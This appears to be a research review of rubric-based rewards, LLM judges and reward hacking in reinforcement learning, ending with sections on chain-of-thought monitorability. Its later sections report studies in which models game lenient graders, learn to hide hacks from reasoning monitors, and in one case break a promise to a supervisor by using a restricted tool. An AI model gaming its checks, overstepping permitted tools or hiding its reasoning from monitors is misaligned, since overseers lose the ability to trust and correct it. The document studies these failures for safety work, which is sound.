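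Han and Kim suggest that an editor that clarifies an ambiguous criterion without human labels may choose a meaning the human raters did not have in mind. Suppose half of the judges take "relevant" to mean "on topic" and half take it to mean "important enough to include". If the rewrite settles on the first meaning but the experts meant the second, the judges will agree on the wrong answer. They recommend using disagreement to find unclear criteria, and a small set of human labels or the original rating instructions to decide what those criteria should mean.

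The study also tested splitting the SummEval guidelines into a list of smaller criteria without rewriting them. This lowered alpha slightly, from 0.577 to 0.556. Agreement with the experts fell from 0.501 to 0.480, though that change could be due to chance. The judges still gave a single score for each quality, so they had a longer list to read but still had to judge the whole quality at once.

Judges can also agree because they make the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch compared language models with "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. They expected such different judges to make different mistakes. From each of seven sets of human ratings, they took the 12 errors that a decision model called Jev made with the most confidence, then checked three language models' verdicts on the same 84 cases. In 96.0% of their verdicts, the language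 models gave the same wrong answer as Jev. Independent errors would have produced about 50.3%. For a second decision model, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. Having the language models read whole rubrics instead of single criteria made little difference.

Some of these errors may be reasonable disagreements with the raters. Of the 72 confident errors on texts that several people had rated, 62 involved cases where the raters disagreed with one another. But the judges also repeated one another's errors on cases where the raters were unanimous.

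Shared errors limit a panel's accuracy. The variance formula for criteria applies to judges too. If five judges' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging their scores reduces the variance to 60% of a single judge's, compared with 20% if the errors are independent. In the tests by Rao and Callison-Burch, no panel was significantly more accurate than its best member. Sending only a decision model's uncertain cases to one of the same language models often saved money but gained at most 2.7 points over the best single judge, even when the researchers used the test data to choose the threshold.

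The results from RuVerBench look more encouraging. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, the average overlap between two judges' errors was only 16.1% on research reports and 20.6% on coding sessions. Both figures are still above chance, since a judge with independent errors would repeat roughly 7% of another's mistakes on research reports and 13% on coding sessions. Peng and colleagues removed ambiguous criteria and asked yes-or-no questions that a person could settle from the evidence, while most ratings in the other study were degrees of a quality, such as how engaging a reply was. A second judge is therefore more likely to catch the first one's mistakes on factual checks than on matters of taste.

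### Where splitting helps and where it costs accuracy

Splitting a judgment into parts is most likely to improve the verdict when each part is easier to judge than the whole and the parts cover what matters. The ibuprofen warning is a good candidate because the judge can look for one specific statement, and having it in the rubric makes the judge more likely to notice if it is missing. If the output is long or the judge tends to approve everything, a separate call for each criterion is usually worthwhile. The judge should also reason before it decides.

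Splitting a judgment into criteria helps less when a criterion, such as "good quality" or "stays in character", is nearly as vague as an overall rating. On RubricEval, Pan and colleagues found that judges did worse than usual on criteria about persona, scope and general quality. A simple average of such criteria can be less accurate than an overall rating if people weigh them unequally. Splitting also makes verdicts less accurate when the judge divides up the answer but the main problem is something it leaves out, or when an answer must meet every criterion and each check is only moderately reliable.

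How much inaccuracy a developer can tolerate depends on how many verdicts go into a decision. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra et al., 2025) scored model-written research plans by the share of ten criteria each plan met. The small grader was too lenient until it was told to list a plan's weaknesses first, which also brought its grades closer to a stronger model's. A panel of three frontier models that compared pairs of plans agreed only weakly with experts, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.297 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). A researcher choosing between two plans should not rely on such a panel, but over hundreds of plans it could still help show which of two models writes better ones, because its random errors partly cancel. Errors cancel less in training, where the policy can learn to produce the answers that a judge gets wrong.

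## What a model learns from one score and from many

Adding up a judge's verdicts can reward the wrong answer even when every verdict is correct, because an answer that misses the most important criterion can make up the lost points by meeting several easy ones. Training gives a policy thousands of chances to learn to produce such answers.

Suppose the developer of the medical chatbot gives the ibuprofen warning a weight of 5. The developer also adds eight easy criteria with a weight of 1 each, such as naming another painkiller, recommending a pharmacist, advising the user to take tablets with food, and ending with a friendly line. One answer gives the warning and meets two of the easy criteria. A longer answer meets all eight but never mentions the drug interaction.

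| | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|
| Drug warning (weight 5) | yes | no |
| Easy criteria met (weight 1 each) | 2 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| **Score** | 7/13 = **0.54** | 8/13 = **0.62** |

The long answer scores higher, although the warning counts five times as much as any other criterion. A weight of 7 would put the short answer ahead. But to guarantee that an answer without the warning never beats one that has it, the developer would have to give the warning more weight than all the other criteria combined. A pass-or-fail reward avoids this problem because it has only one criterion, so an answer that fails it can't make up the loss elsewhere.

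### What each criterion pays

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a study of rubric training in medicine and three other fields, works out the incentive. Let $p_i$ be the probability that the policy's answer meets criterion $i$, and $w_i$ the weight of that criterion. If all the weights are positive, the expected score under a weighted sum, and the amount it rises as $p_i$ rises, are

$$E[R] = \frac{\sum_i w_i p_i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad \frac{\partial E[R]}{\partial p_i} = \frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j}$$

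The second expression is a constant. Meeting a criterion adds a fixed amount to the score, however hard it is to meet and whatever else the answer gets right. Suppose the policy can learn a template that raises its chance of meeting each of six easy criteria from 20% to 90%. That adds 6 × 0.7 / 13, or 0.32, to its expected score. Learning enough pharmacology to raise its chance of giving the warning from 20% to 40% adds only 0.08. The score therefore rewards the template more, but this doesn't show that a training algorithm will find it.

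The incentive changes if some criteria must hold together. The developer could put the warning, the other painkiller and the pharmacist in one group worth 7, and pay for the group only if an answer meets all three. The other six criteria form a second group worth 6. If the short answer's two easy criteria are the painkiller and the pharmacist, it still scores 0.54, but the long answer falls to 0.46. If the policy meets each criterion independently of the others, the payment for criterion $i$ in group $k$ becomes

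$$\frac{\partial E[R]}{\partial p_i} = \frac{W_k}{\sum_\ell W_\ell} \prod_{j \in k,\; j \neq i} p_j$$

where $W_k$ is the total weight of the group. Take a policy that gives the warning 10% of the time and meets each of the other two criteria 90% of the time. Under the sum, the pharmacist criterion paid 0.077 and the warning 0.38. Now they pay 0.048 and 0.44, so improving the easy criterion is worth less until the policy gets the hard one right.

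Grouping criteria weakens the training signal early in training. If the policy meets each of the three criteria only 10% of the time, improving any one of them raises the average score by about 0.005. Nearly every answer fails the group, and GRPO can't learn from differences in which criteria those answers met because they all get the same group score.

### Higher scores, worse answers

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested whether policies learn to compensate in this way by training Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on medical questions with a weighted sum as the reward. It then graded the model's answers to HealthBench questions on coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on the detailed criteria written for each question, which resemble the training rubrics. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria that practicing physicians wrote and that the training never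 used, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly.

Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. A developer who tracked only coverage would have seen steady progress. Most of the drop in appropriateness came early. In a repeat run that saved the model at intervals, it fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 of 300 steps.

The trained policy wrote about four times as much as the untrained one. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever," it replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case. One criterion requires that the answer not bury the emergency referral in text.

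The language model DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded both measures. On HealthBench's physician labels, it was almost as accurate as the average physician (0.62 against 0.65 on a combined measure of accuracy). The size of the drop depends on the judge, though. DeepSeek-V4-Pro measured a loss of 28 points, while a judge from the same family as the training judge measured a loss of 8. Two judges that were given no rubric also preferred the untrained model's medical answers, in 66% and 94% of the pairs they could decide.

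The incentive was visible before any training. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical questions and had the training judge score them again. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points on a 100-point scale. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. A developer could run this test on any rubric with a few hundred judgments.

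### Is the sum to blame?

Long answers, badly chosen weights or the training data could also have caused the drop, so the researchers changed one thing at a time. The table shows averages over three training runs.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, length limit halved | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria tripled in weight | 25.3 | 32.0 |
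| Weighted sum, strong penalty for drifting from the untrained model | 49.3 | 28.4 |
| Same criteria in groups that must hold together | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall rating | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Halving the length limit made answers 42% shorter but hardly more appropriate. Tripling the weight of critical criteria didn't help either, which fits the ibuprofen example, since a tripled criterion can still weigh less than the two dozen others combined. The penalty for drifting preserved appropriateness mainly by stopping the policy from learning. Fine-tuning the model to imitate good answers from the same rubric dataset raised appropriateness to 66.3, so the data alone did not cause the collapse. However, this method made the model worse in other ways, including a 5.7-point drop on a medical exam.

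Changing only how the verdicts were combined recovered some of the lost appropriateness. Grouping the same criteria without rewording them recovered about a third, and having the judge read the whole list and give a single rating recovered 38%. Compensation may help explain why Gunjal and colleagues also got better results from a single rating, although such a rating doesn't show which criteria failed.

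The researchers' own method, ProRubric, has a language model sort the criteria into two to five groups before training and rewrite each group as a short description. Each description ends with a condition that makes an answer fail the whole group. In an example about a user with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, ProRubric sorted 32 criteria into four groups. An answer fails the group on recognizing an emergency if it omits urgent medical evaluation or presents the situation as not urgent.

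ProRubric raised appropriateness by 10.8 points and coverage by 2.9 points over the weighted sum. With an 8-billion-parameter model, appropriateness was 45.8 instead of 29.5. ProRubric also had the highest average over seven benchmarks of the methods tested, but for the smaller model it beat the weighted sum by only 1.3 points. It did worse on ResearchQA, a set of research questions where the aim is broad coverage.

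It also remained 17 points below the untrained model on appropriateness, and ProRubric's answers were still three times as long as the untrained model's. The groups' points are still added together, so a policy can make up for points lost in one group with points from another. In the car accident rubric, the emergency group has 59 of the 233 points, so an answer that failed it could earn 75% of the reward from the other three groups. Merging all the groups into one removed this trade but did not raise appropriateness further, and in about two thirds of the sets of answers sampled in training, every answer then earned the same reward.

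The results for other subjects are less clear. On a general measure of appropriateness, training with a weighted sum lowered scores by 11.2 points in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised them by 16.0 in writing. In science, grouping the original criteria recovered little of the loss, and only ProRubric's rewritten groups recovered most of it. The two judges without a rubric also disagreed on the science answers, one strongly preferring the trained policy and the other the untrained one. The case against a weighted sum is therefore strongest in medicine, where missing one decision can make the rest of an answer worthless.

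### When the judge gives credit too easily

The weighted sum does harm even if every verdict is correct. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two other ways that training against a rubric can fail. The judge may credit criteria that the answer doesn't meet, or the rubric may omit things that matter. The paper measures the first by comparing the training judge with a panel of three stronger models applying the same rubric to the same answers, and the second by comparing strong judges that had the rubric with strong judges that did not.

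Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on about 19,800 science prompts. For each subject, one run used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another used a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B. Before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while the strong judge agreed with it on 92% of both.

Their main measure is the exploitation rate. Every 25 training steps, they listed the criteria that the training judge now credited but had not credited at the previous check. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit that all three panel members rejected:

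$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum w \, N \, J}{\sum w \, N}$$

Here $w$ is the weight of a criterion, $N$ is 1 if the credit is new, and $J$ is 1 if the whole panel rejects the credit. Both $N$ and $J$ are 0 otherwise. If a policy gains credit for 100 equally weighted criteria and the panel unanimously rejects 65 of those credits, the rate is 65%. The measure is conservative because one dissenting panel member is enough to keep a credit from counting as rejected.

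| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak (GPT-4o-mini) | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong (GPT-OSS-120B) | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak judge, most of the policy's apparent gains late in training were false credit. The policy's answers also got worse. Its HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the weak judge's score kept rising. This decline suggests that the rate of false credit did not rise only because real improvement had run out, leaving mainly borderline cases that the judge scores inconsistently. With the strong judge, the HealthBench score rose until about step 350 and then held steady. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, exploited the weak judge at about the same rate as the small one.

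Mahmoud and colleagues had language models sort all 53,447 false credits by type of error. In 36.0% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the judge accepted an answer that met only some of them. In 34.6%, the judge credited something that the answer implied but never stated. In the remaining 29.4%, it accepted a related idea or the right general topic in place of the specific claim. The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the proportions were nearly the same and barely changed during training. Peng and colleagues found that judges of finished agent outputs also accept partly met criteria, so the policy seems to multiply mistakes that judges already make.

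A panel of three frontier models is too expensive for many teams, so Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a warning sign in the policy. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, had it write answers, and measured how much less probable those answers became under the policy when the rubric was removed. This gap narrows as the policy learns to meet the rubric without having it in the prompt. In training with the weak judge, the gap stopped narrowing midway through, within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. The weak judge's own score gave no such signal.

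### What the rubric leaves out

A stronger judge did not solve the second problem. Mahmoud and colleagues took the medical policy trained with the strong judge and compared its answers with the untrained model's. Judge models given the rubric chose the trained policy's answer on 85.8% of prompts, but without the rubric the same models chose the untrained model's answer on 78.4%.

Without the rubric, the judges rated completeness 1.07 points higher after training, on a scale from 1 to 7. They rated factual correctness 0.85 points lower, relevance 1.10 lower and conciseness 2.91 lower. The judges were instructed to prefer a short, accurate answer to a long one with several errors, which may have enlarged the gap, but many users would probably have the same preference.

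The rubrics contained little that could penalize such answers. Criteria that reward an answer for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, carried 90.2% of the weight, and only 8.6% went to criteria that check for errors or forbid something. A rubric's author can list the facts an answer should contain, but not every way it might be wrong, vague or bloated. Over training, the share of inclusion criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of criteria met for avoiding errors or forbidden content fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain was for safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%, which a policy can add to any answer without knowing more medicine.

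This evidence is correlational, and Mahmoud and colleagues trained each version only once. HealthBench's own rubrics, which give 22.5% of their weight to errors and prohibitions, showed the same pattern on a smaller scale.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the loss of quality mainly to the weighted sum, while Mahmoud and colleagues attribute it to missing criteria. An experiment in the first paper suggests that both are partly right. It added one criterion to every rubric, requiring the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. With the weighted sum unchanged, appropriateness rose from 26.0 to 34.2, nearly as much as grouping the original criteria had achieved. With ProRubric's groups as well, it reached 43.1. The new criterion closely resembles what the test measures, so some gain was expected. The judge also applied it badly. In a sample of answers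 produced before training that the judge had failed on this criterion, a stronger judge considered about half of the failures unwarranted.

Both studies could trace the hacking to particular criteria because the judges recorded a verdict on each one. If the training judge and the panel had given only total scores, Mahmoud and colleagues could have seen that the two disagreed, but not that disclaimers had multiplied while accuracy fell. The training judge's verdicts alone would not have been enough, because they showed the policy meeting more and more criteria. The false credits became visible only when a more reliable judge checked the same list.

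### Changing which criteria count

If a policy exploits a rubric because the same criteria earn reward at every step, a developer could vary the criteria. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) leaves out a random 30 to 50% of each rubric's criteria at every training step. Within a step, it scores all answers to a prompt on the same reduced rubric, so their scores remain comparable. The judge still checks every criterion in one call, but only its verdicts on the remaining criteria count toward the score.

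On average, leaving out criteria at random does not change which answers training favors, but it makes some advantages less dependable. Suppose two answers each lead the rest of their group by 3 points, one through a single criterion worth 3 and the other through three criteria worth 1 each. If each criterion has a 50% chance of dropping out, the first lead is either 3 or 0 and has a variance of 2.25, while the second has a variance of 0.75. Training should therefore reinforce broad improvements more steadily than a trick that satisfies one criterion. Yang and colleagues offer this as intuition and don't claim to have shown that it is the mechanism.

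They trained models on medical and science rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much, also graded the models' answers to benchmark questions outside the training set. The table shows the stronger judge's scores for an 8-billion-parameter model.

| Criteria left out | Medicine, best score | Medicine, average over steps 400–600 | Science, best score | Science, average over steps 400–600 |
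|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't prevent it. Even with half the criteria dropped, the science score fell 16.4 points from its peak. A team that could recognize the peak and stop there would do much better than one that continued with dropout, so the method is most useful to teams that can't afford the stronger judge. Results for smaller models were mixed, and in medicine, dropping 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than dropping none.

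Dropout is less effective when several criteria in a rubric reward the same thing. If three criteria reward a tidy layout and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues also tried grouping similar criteria and dropping them as a block, which would remove the reward for layout half the time. This further improved the stronger judge's scores in both subjects and at every model size.

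POW3R, the method in *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally*, gives more weight to criteria on which the policy's answers differ, whereas dropout spreads training more evenly across criteria. It beat ordinary rubric training in 24 of 30 comparisons, including on the share of answers that met every required criterion. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) also found that it outperformed ordinary training, by about 0.9 points on average.

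Yang and colleagues found the reverse when they tested POW3R's medical answers on questions from outside the training set. Late in training, POW3R scored 27.0, against 28.2 for ordinary training, and the weak judge wrongly marked more of its criteria as met. They suggest that the criteria on which answers differ are often the ones the policy is starting to game, so giving them more weight speeds up the gaming. POW3R's best score during training was about the same as the ordinary method's, and the test used one run with default settings. A developer might still want POW3R's faster learning, provided they use a second judge to decide when to stop training.

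*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* borrows from educational testing, where item response theory estimates how difficult each exam question is and how well it separates strong students from weak ones. The method predicts both properties for each rubric criterion from the criterion's text and uses them in the reward. It scored 0.8 points above POW3R on average, and its typical answers were 11 to 48% shorter than those from ordinary rubric training. The shorter answers are encouraging because gaming a rubric often makes answers longer, but they don't show that the answers are more accurate.

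### Rubrics for the best answers

Another remedy is to write criteria that remain useful once the policy has become good. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, argue that a reward's errors do most damage among the answers it ranks highest. Many training methods maximize the reward minus a penalty, of strength $\beta$, for drifting from the original model. The ideal result multiplies the original probability of each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward:

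$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Suppose the original policy's rewards are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and $\beta$ is 0.1. After training, the answers that the reward ranks in the top tenth make up 63% of the policy's output, and those in the bottom half make up less than 1%. Errors in the reward therefore hardly change the policy if they mix up bad answers with terrible ones, but they make most of its output worse if they mix up excellent answers with good ones, or with answers that only look good.

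Ordinary rubrics often can't separate two strong answers, because both meet the same criteria. Zhang and colleagues take answers from stronger models, score them with the current rubric, and show the top two to a language model, which writes criteria that tell them apart. They then repeat the process. For one patient with serious symptoms, two tied answers differed only in whether they called for urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis, so the model added that as a criterion.

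In healthcare, a policy trained on the original rubrics beat a strong comparison model 21.7% of the time, while one trained on rubrics refined with four varied pairs of strong answers beat it 34.4% of the time. Performance still declined from over-optimization, but much later. The refined rubrics picked the better of two strong answers 47.9% of the time, up from 40.3%, with ties counted as errors, so a policy still has plenty to exploit. The model that wrote the criteria also judged the comparisons with the other model, but scores also improved on HealthBench, which uses criteria written by physicians.

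Zhang and colleagues kept the weighted average for simplicity, though they acknowledge it is not the best way to combine criteria. Their method changes the criteria, while groups like ProRubric's change how the criteria are combined, so the two could be used together. *RubricArmor* (2026), which also repairs rubrics before training, reports a further gain over *Chasing the Tail*. It led in 13 of 15 comparisons when three small models were trained on rubrics from each method.

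### Exploits in a single learned score

A reward model trained on people's preferences also pays for easy features, but it has no list of criteria that would reveal them. Suppose raters choose the longer of two otherwise equal answers 60% of the time. In the Bradley-Terry model, the score difference that best fits those choices is

$$\ln\frac{0.6}{0.4} \approx 0.41$$

The policy can therefore gain 0.41 points by padding an answer, just as it could gain 1/13 under the ibuprofen rubric by adding a friendly closing line.

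According to *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, reward models and judges that return one overall verdict are prone to length bias and can be exploited through style. Longer training makes these faults more harmful. Yang and colleagues compare their results with earlier work on learned reward models by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, in which true quality rose and then declined as the policy continued to optimize the score. The rubric-trained policies followed the same pattern, so breaking a reward into criteria does not by itself prevent over-optimization. It also does not prevent padding, as the reply about the baby's fever shows.

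Rubrics have a clearer advantage when data are scarce. Zhang and colleagues found that adding 5,000 answers from stronger models to the training data did not help a Bradley-Terry reward model guide their policy. A reward model can learn superficial features of a stronger model's style, which are little help in judging which of the policy's own answers is better. Millions of examples can overcome this, but a specialized field such as healthcare may not have that many, while comparing a few answers can be enough to write a rubric that states the relevant difference.

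### Learning what the grader wants

Besides specific exploits, a policy might learn the more general strategy of working out what the grader rewards and doing that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. It differs from reward hacking. A model that always skips difficult software tests may be doing so out of habit, with no idea of a grader. A reward-seeking model may behave well as long as it believes the grader rewards good behavior.

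The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organization Apollo Research, studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that focused on capabilities, with no safety training. In one test, a user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt showed a grader that rewarded even ones. A version from late in the run reasoned that it should satisfy the grader and answered 4. In tests designed to provoke such reasoning, the models wrote about what the grader would reward in 30 to 32% of transcripts.

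A written chain of thought is an unreliable measure, because a model can act on a belief about the grader without mentioning it. Simply telling the model what the grader prefers does not work well either, since it may recognize the statement as a test. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the model's beliefs through further training. They wrote thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts in which, for example, graders reward one style of code and users prefer another. One copy of the model trained on these documents, and a second copy trained on documents with the preferences reversed. A companion post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), defines the grader gap as

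$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

The first term is how often the model uses feature $f$ when it believes the grader $G$ wants it and another party $D$ wants the opposite. The second is how often it uses $f$ when those preferences are reversed. If a model uses a coding style 80% of the time in the first case and 30% in the second, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favor. The two parties want opposite things because a model that cares only about users might otherwise assume users want whatever the grader rewards.

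Across 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favor tended to grow during o3's training, while gaps between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little. The researchers also trained models to please one known party, and in a set of short coding tasks the method identified the right party each time. The gap was 86 points for a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that another group had trained to hack rewards, compared with 33 for the original.

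The most worrying result comes from a task in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it could not finish the task without the tool. A late version of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. An earlier version did so 40% and 24% of the time. Before it read any of the documents, the late version already broke its promise at a rate close to 87%. A developer who saw only the 9% would have concluded that the model was honest.

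These results apply to the tasks tested and to models without safety training. The invented documents might also have influenced the models in unintended ways, although the researchers matched the two sets for length and variety. The study did not compare training on a single score with training on a rubric, so it can't show which produces more reward-seeking.

A rubric may still strongly reward a policy for guessing the grader's criteria. When Mahmoud and colleagues put the medical rubrics in the prompt, their panel gave the untrained policy 0.75, compared with 0.25 without them. Training with the weak judge never raised the score above 0.38 when the rubrics were hidden from the policy. A policy that could predict the criteria from the question would therefore gain far more than this one gained from training. Some of that gain would be real, since many criteria describe what a good answer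 contains, but the policy would be rewarded just as much for predicting the bad criteria as the good ones.

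## What happens to explanations when they are trained on

A policy can learn what a monitor penalizes in its chain of thought, just as it can learn what a grader rewards in its answers. Supporters of the third position therefore warn that rewarding or penalizing what a model writes about itself destroys the value of that writing as evidence. Experiments support this warning when training penalizes admissions, but some rewards have made reasoning more useful to a monitor.

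### Two ways to avoid a penalty

Suppose an honest attempt at a hard coding task passes the tests 20% of the time and a hack passes 90% of the time. A monitor reads the reasoning, and the developer subtracts a penalty $\lambda$ from the reward of any answer it flags. The monitor flags 90% of the hacks that the policy discusses openly, 5% of those it doesn't mention, and no honest attempts. The expected rewards are

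$$E[\text{honest}] = 0.2, \quad E[\text{open hack}] = 0.9 - 0.9\lambda, \quad E[\text{silent hack}] = 0.9 - 0.05\lambda$$

Honest work earns more reward than an open hack once the penalty exceeds 0.78, but it earns more than a silent hack only once the penalty exceeds 14. Below 14, a silent hack earns the most reward, and it is also easier to learn than honest success.

Raising the penalty may not help, because monitors also flag honest work. If this monitor flagged 5% of honest attempts, the penalty would reduce the average reward for honest work as much as for silent hacking, and no value of $\lambda$ would give honest work the higher reward.

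In March 2025, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI gave the first clear demonstration of the problem by training a policy against a monitor that read its chain of thought. According to the summary in *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026), such training can teach a policy to keep misbehaving while making the misbehavior harder to see in its reasoning. Researchers call this obfuscation. In July 2025, researchers from several AI laboratories warned in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) that the ability to monitor reasoning may be fragile, and asked developers to consider how their training decisions affect it.

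### An accidental test at Google

Google has since published figures from a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, use the run to illustrate why the company does not penalize a model's written reasoning. The run was small and did not contribute to any production model. The figures come from a passage in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong.

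During training, hacking-related wording became 61% less frequent in the policy's reasoning, while solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the policy never mentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks rose in proportion to those features, silent hacks roughly quadrupled and openly discussed hacks fell by only about 10%. A developer who measured hacking by counting suspicious words would have concluded that it had fallen sharply when it had increased.

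In a comparable run after Google had stopped exposing the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty made the policy mention its hacks less, but not that it caused the increase in hacking, because the comparison covers only what the policy wrote about its hacks. The penalty also did only partial damage, since nearly two thirds of the hacks still appeared in the reasoning at the end.

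### Weak pressure and rare admissions

Similar accidents have affected released models. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines a case where some of OpenAI's graders could read the reasoning of the policies they scored. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the training attempts. Anthropic made the same mistake in 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes for Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

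OpenAI investigated and found little damage. Access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores, and a standard measure of how well monitors could read the models stayed fairly constant. OpenAI also ran experiments that deliberately put pressure on the reasoning. Nearly all of them affected more samples than the accident had in any released model, but the properties OpenAI measured did not change substantially. Redwood Research, a safety research organization, judged that OpenAI's investigation removed about 80% of the extra concern the accident had raised about deploying the models.

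The rest of the concern is about rare admissions. Suppose a policy mentions a desire for power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader penalizes only those attempts. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, that would be 15 in every million attempts. The average score would hardly move, but a very large training run could still contain enough penalized attempts to teach the policy to stop mentioning the goal. A general test of monitoring would probably miss the change too. Redwood Research put the chance that something like this had happened at about 3%. A monitor might still catch such a model when it tried to do harm, but the developer would have lost an early clue that it wanted to.

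### Feedback on the answer alone

Hiding the reasoning from the grader does not fully protect it, because the same weights produce both the reasoning and the answer. If training teaches a policy to write answers that don't mention a hack, the habit can carry over to its reasoning. A chain of thought that doesn't mention the hack may also be more likely to lead to an answer that doesn't, so rewarding the answer would reinforce the omission in both. This is called spillover. Hadida, Bhanji and colleagues (2026) studied it directly and, according to Anwar and colleagues, found that obfuscation learned from feedback on outputs can extend to tasks outside training. Redwood Research thinks spillover could well matter more than the small amount of accidental grading at OpenAI.

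An earlier paper from the same group as *Monitorability Is Trainable* shows that reasoning can become misleading when training rewards only the answer. In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on hard mathematics problems with a faulty checker that accepted the correct answer or any negative number. The prompt hinted at the fault. The model learned to write plausible working, including correct steps, and then give a negative number. A monitor that read the working became much worse at identifying the hacks. The same thing happened when a model translated theorems into Lean and the checker tested only whether the result compiled, so an empty statement could pass.

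A negative number requires no working, so the reward did nothing to keep the policy's working connected to its answer. The disconnect may therefore not be a way of avoiding detection, but the monitor loses its evidence either way.

Adding a reward for looking honest to the monitor made matters worse in all three of the paper's environments. In the third, a set of programming tasks, the policy saw two tests, and the researchers hid another to detect code that worked only on the visible ones. The monitor's reward reduced hacking for about 400 steps, but then the policy learned to write reasoning that fooled the monitor and went back to hacking.

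The misleading reasoning was not obviously bad. Another language model rated how completely the reasoning accounted for the answer, from 0 to 4. The monitor's reward raised that rating from 0.8 to 1.7 on the programming tasks and from 2.1 to 3.3 in mathematics, even as the monitor became less accurate. Readability ratings stayed close to 4 throughout. A developer who checked only whether the reasoning was clear and detailed would have concluded that training had improved it.

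### Pressure for shorter reasoning

Developers also train policies to reason in fewer words, because long chains of thought take time and computing power. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that longer chains are typically easier to monitor, which suggests that shortening them might remove useful evidence. But a length penalty doesn't specifically discourage admissions, which may need only one sentence.

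Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, tested this on three open models with three methods of shortening their reasoning. In one test, they added a misleading sentence to a medical question, such as a claim that most colleagues favored option A. A monitor had to tell from the reasoning whether the sentence had changed the answer. After training, the models' reasoning acknowledged such influences about as often as before, except under very heavy compression.

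The researchers also measured how well the reasoning helped another model predict the policy's answers to similar questions. If the predictor is right a share $a_{\text{no}}$ of the time without the reasoning and $a_{\text{cot}}$ with it, the gain is

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{a_{\text{cot}} - a_{\text{no}}}{1 - a_{\text{no}}}$$

Gain is the share of errors that the reasoning removed, so a rise in accuracy from 60% to 70% is a gain of 25%. Shortening reduced the gain significantly in 11 of 15 settings. Most of the loss came from the policies answering less consistently, which no explanation could have made up for.

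Before training for shorter reasoning, one model predicted diabetes almost entirely from patients' glucose levels, and its reasoning gave glucose as the deciding factor. After training, it predicted diabetes in about half of its answers for patients with prediabetic levels and a quarter for those with normal levels. Its reasoning hardly changed and still presented prediabetic glucose as the main risk factor. The gain from reading that reasoning fell from 76.7% to 11.8%.

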